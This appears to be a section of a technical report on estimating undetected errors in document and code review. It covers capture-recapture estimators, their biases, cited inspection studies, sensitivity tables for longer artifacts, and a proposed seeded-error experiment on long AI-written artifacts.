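If two proofreaders each find 10 errors and have 5 in common, the estimated total is 20. Biologists use the same formula to count animals in the *capture-recapture* method, where they mark some, release them and see how many they catch again. The proofreaders don't need to be equally good, because their detection rates, p and q, cancel.

A single document is enough to estimate the defect rate when we know which defects the inspectors found in common. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) deals with the harder case in which nobody has recorded this, and the estimate then requires data from several items.

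Klazar's *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2026) bounds the probability that Pólya's estimate of the total number of errors is far off when the proofreaders are independent. If each proofreader catches half the errors, the bound guarantees an estimate within 20% of the true number 95% of the time only when there are about 34,000 errors or more. A common approximation suggests that about 100 errors would be enough, and that with 20 errors the estimate would typically be off by four or five.

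If some errors are easier to find than others, the estimate is too low however many errors there are, because both reviewers tend to catch the easy ones and this makes c too large. In the earlier case, two people each spend two and a half hours on all 1,000 lines of the running example, with detection on the mixed-difficulty curve. Each finds 6.7 errors on average, and 3.3 of these are found by both, so Pólya's estimate is 13.3 errors. Together they find 10, so they would conclude that about three are left, when there are actually 10. A ceiling that both reviewers share also makes the estimate too low, since errors that neither can see are not counted in a, b or c.

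*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) measures this bias by simulating inspections of documents with 30 defects each. When all the defects were equally easy and both inspectors were good, the median estimate was 3% too low. When a third of the defects were hard, so that each inspector caught 72% of the easy ones and 8% of the hard ones, it was 30% too low. With a milder difference, 48% against 32%, it was 7% too low. When inspectors found very few defects, they often had none in common, and the formula divided by zero. Chapman's variant, (a + 1)(b + 1)/(c + 1) − 1, never divides by zero, and El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend it for two inspectors.

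They also argue that a biased estimate can be good enough for deciding whether to inspect again. If inspectors found 20 of 30 defects and the estimated total is 24, they appear to have caught 83% instead of 67%. An organization that requires 57% would accept the document either way. In the running example, though, the two reviewers would appear to have caught 75% of the errors when they had caught 50%, so the same rule would wrongly accept the document.

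With real people, the estimates also tend to be low. Briand and colleagues tested six estimators on documents with 15 to 29 known defects, each read by six to eight professionals. No estimator was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the best one for three inspectors was typically 27% too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimates and proposed correcting them with a factor based on experience. Briand and colleagues tried a correction based on other inspections but concluded that it had theoretical limits, which their data confirmed.

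The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers find few errors in common, as when one concentrates on security and the other on arithmetic. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* used requirements documents with natural defects and found that estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second. Asking inspectors what share of the errors they have found may work about as well. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which such guesses had a median error of zero.

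### Errors discovered later

Errors that turn up in testing or use give only a minimum for U, because others may never turn up. Fagan's detection rate at Aetna was an upper limit for the same reason.

The defect count depends on how long people wait. Krutauz and colleagues count a defect against a release only if someone reports it before the next release comes out, so an error that surfaces two releases later counts against the wrong one. When they modeled such counts in Qt, a software toolkit, and in Google's Chrome browser, models without measures of review fit as well as models with them, and the apparent effect of review changed from one release to the next. One reason is that defect density and detection were confounded. Changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files that already had many defects, and such files also had more defects later.

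Errors that users report later are more useful for measuring how undetected errors grow with length than for measuring their total. If users eventually report 40% of undetected errors at every length, the reported errors grow with the same exponent as U, because the 40% is a constant factor. But users may exercise a smaller fraction of a longer program, in which case the share they report would fall with length and the estimated exponent would be too small.

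All three methods tend to make review look better than it is. Easy seeded errors, reviewers who catch the same errors, and a short wait for bug reports each lower the estimate of undetected errors. Even if all three estimates are similar, the true number may be well above them.

### How much the answer moves

Some unknowns affect a forecast more than others. The table extends the running example from 1,000 to 10,000 lines and changes one assumption at a time. Except in the row where hours grow, reviewers have five hours at either length, so their pace rises from 200 to 2,000 lines an hour.

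| Assumption | Undetected errors at 1,000 lines | Undetected errors at 10,000 lines | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (exponential curve) | 10 | 187 | 18.7-fold |
| 70% detection ceiling | 10 | 184 | 18.4-fold |
| Easy and hard errors mixed | 10 | 182 | 18.2-fold |
| Careful reading until time runs out | 10 | 190 | 19-fold |
| Density of 0.04 | 20 | 373 | 18.7-fold |
| McCann's line, starting from a 15% miss rate | 3 | 200 | 67-fold |
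| Density falls with length (α = −0.5) | 10 | 59 | 5.9-fold |
| Density rises with length (α = 0.3) | 10 | 372 | 37-fold |
| Hours grow with length (β = 0.5) | 10 | 161 | 16-fold |

When reviewers start by missing half the errors, the shape of the detection curve barely affects how much undetected errors grow, because under every curve reviewers miss over 90% of errors at 2,000 lines an hour.

The earlier bound U ≤ δL sets a limit on the growth. If the starting miss rate is m and density is constant, undetected errors are δLm at the original length and at most δgL at g times that length. They therefore grow by a factor of at most

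g/m

If review hours grow no faster than length, reviewers don't slow down, so undetected errors grow by at least the same factor as length, g. A document ten times as long therefore has 10 to 20 times as many undetected errors if reviewers missed half of the errors in the shorter one, and 10 to 67 times as many if they missed 15%.

The shape of the curve also matters more when the starting miss rate is low. If reviewers miss 15% of errors at 1,000 lines, undetected errors grow 43-fold between 1,000 and 10,000 lines on the mixed-difficulty curve, 55-fold on the exponential curve and 67-fold on McCann's line. Forecasts for long work are therefore least certain for teams that review short work best.

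Ordinary inspection records are enough to calculate the limit, even though they overstate the share of defects that reviewers find. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a literature review in which inspections found 57% of defects on average. The miss rate of 43% gives a limit of 23-fold. If the inspectors missed more than that, the true limit is lower, so 23-fold is still a valid upper bound.

The same reasoning fails for the number of errors. The two reviewers who used Pólya's estimate believed that their 1,000 lines had 13.3 errors. They would conclude that 10,000 lines can have at most 133 undetected errors, but the mixed-difficulty curve gives 182. Because they underestimated the density of errors, any total they forecast from it will be too low by the same proportion.

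If error density changes with length, the limit becomes g^(1+α)/m, which is useful only if α is known. For α = 0.3 and a starting miss rate of 50%, the limit is 40-fold instead of 20-fold.

### What the evidence pins down

The ratings below apply to the kind of work the studies covered, which was mostly code written by people. The last column shows how much undetected errors grow when length increases tenfold and the other assumptions stay as in the running example.

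| Parameter | Rating | Basis | Growth over a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density, δ | Loosely bounded | About 1 to 80 errors per thousand lines, depending on what people count and when | No effect on growth, but U changes in proportion |
| Change of density with length, α | Unknown | Studies disagree about its sign | 5.9-fold at −0.5, 37-fold at 0.3 |
| Starting miss rate | Measured, probably too low | Course data and inspection records | At most 17-fold from 58%, at most 67-fold from 15% |
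| Curve shape | Loosely bounded | Speed studies in which reviewers mostly chose their own pace | 18- to 19-fold from a 50% miss rate |
| Detection ceiling | Unknown | Review counts cannot separate it from density | 18.4-fold at 70%, 18.7-fold with none |
| Growth of hours, β | Loosely bounded | About 0.3 at one company, if hours per reviewer stayed the same | 10-fold at 1, 18.7-fold at 0 |

The rating for the starting miss rate is the most generous. Many studies have measured this rate, but nearly all counted only errors that somebody eventually found. For long AI-written reports, "unknown" would be a fairer rating.

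The ceiling and α are both unknown, but for planning reviews of long work, α is the weakest part of the model and deserves more effort to estimate. Moving α from −0.5 to 0.3 changes the tenfold forecast by a factor of six, while a 70% ceiling changes it by less than 2%. The ceiling does matter a great deal to a team that hopes to remove nearly every error by reading slowly.

### An experiment to measure α

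The earlier design for measuring α compares randomly chosen lines from short and long artifacts, and it relies on reviewers reading slowly enough to find nearly every error. Seeding known errors would show what share reviewers catch at each length, so reviewers could read 200 lines an hour instead of 50.

Suppose one AI system writes 20 artifacts of 1,000 lines and 20 of 10,000 lines on similar subjects. The experimenters take a random 200-line stretch from each artifact, which gives them 4,000 lines at each length, and plant five errors in every stretch. Reviewers who don't know which errors were planted then read the stretches at 200 lines an hour, for 40 hours in all, and can consult the rest of each artifact.

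At the running example's rates, reviewers would find about 40 natural errors and 50 of the 100 seeded ones in the stretches from the short artifacts. In the stretches from the long artifacts, they would find the same numbers if α is 0, but about 80 natural errors if α is 0.3. Dividing the natural errors found by the share of seeded errors caught gives the error density at each length, and the ratio of the two densities gives α. With 200 seeded errors in total, the expected estimates for α = 0 and α = 0.3 would be about 2.6 standard errors apart.

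That calculation assumes that errors are independent. If errors in the same stretch have a correlation of 0.2, five of them provide as much information as 2.8 independent errors, so the experiment has to be 1.8 times as large. It would take 36 artifacts at each length, about 360 seeded errors and 72 reviewer hours, assuming that natural errors cluster to the same degree.

Musa's objection matters less here than usual. If the seeded errors are easier to find than the real ones by the same factor at both lengths, both density estimates are too low by that factor, which cancels in their ratio. However, some seeded errors must contradict a distant passage, because such errors probably get harder to find as the artifact grows. If every seeded error were visible within a single line, the experiment would not measure that loss of detection and would underestimate α.
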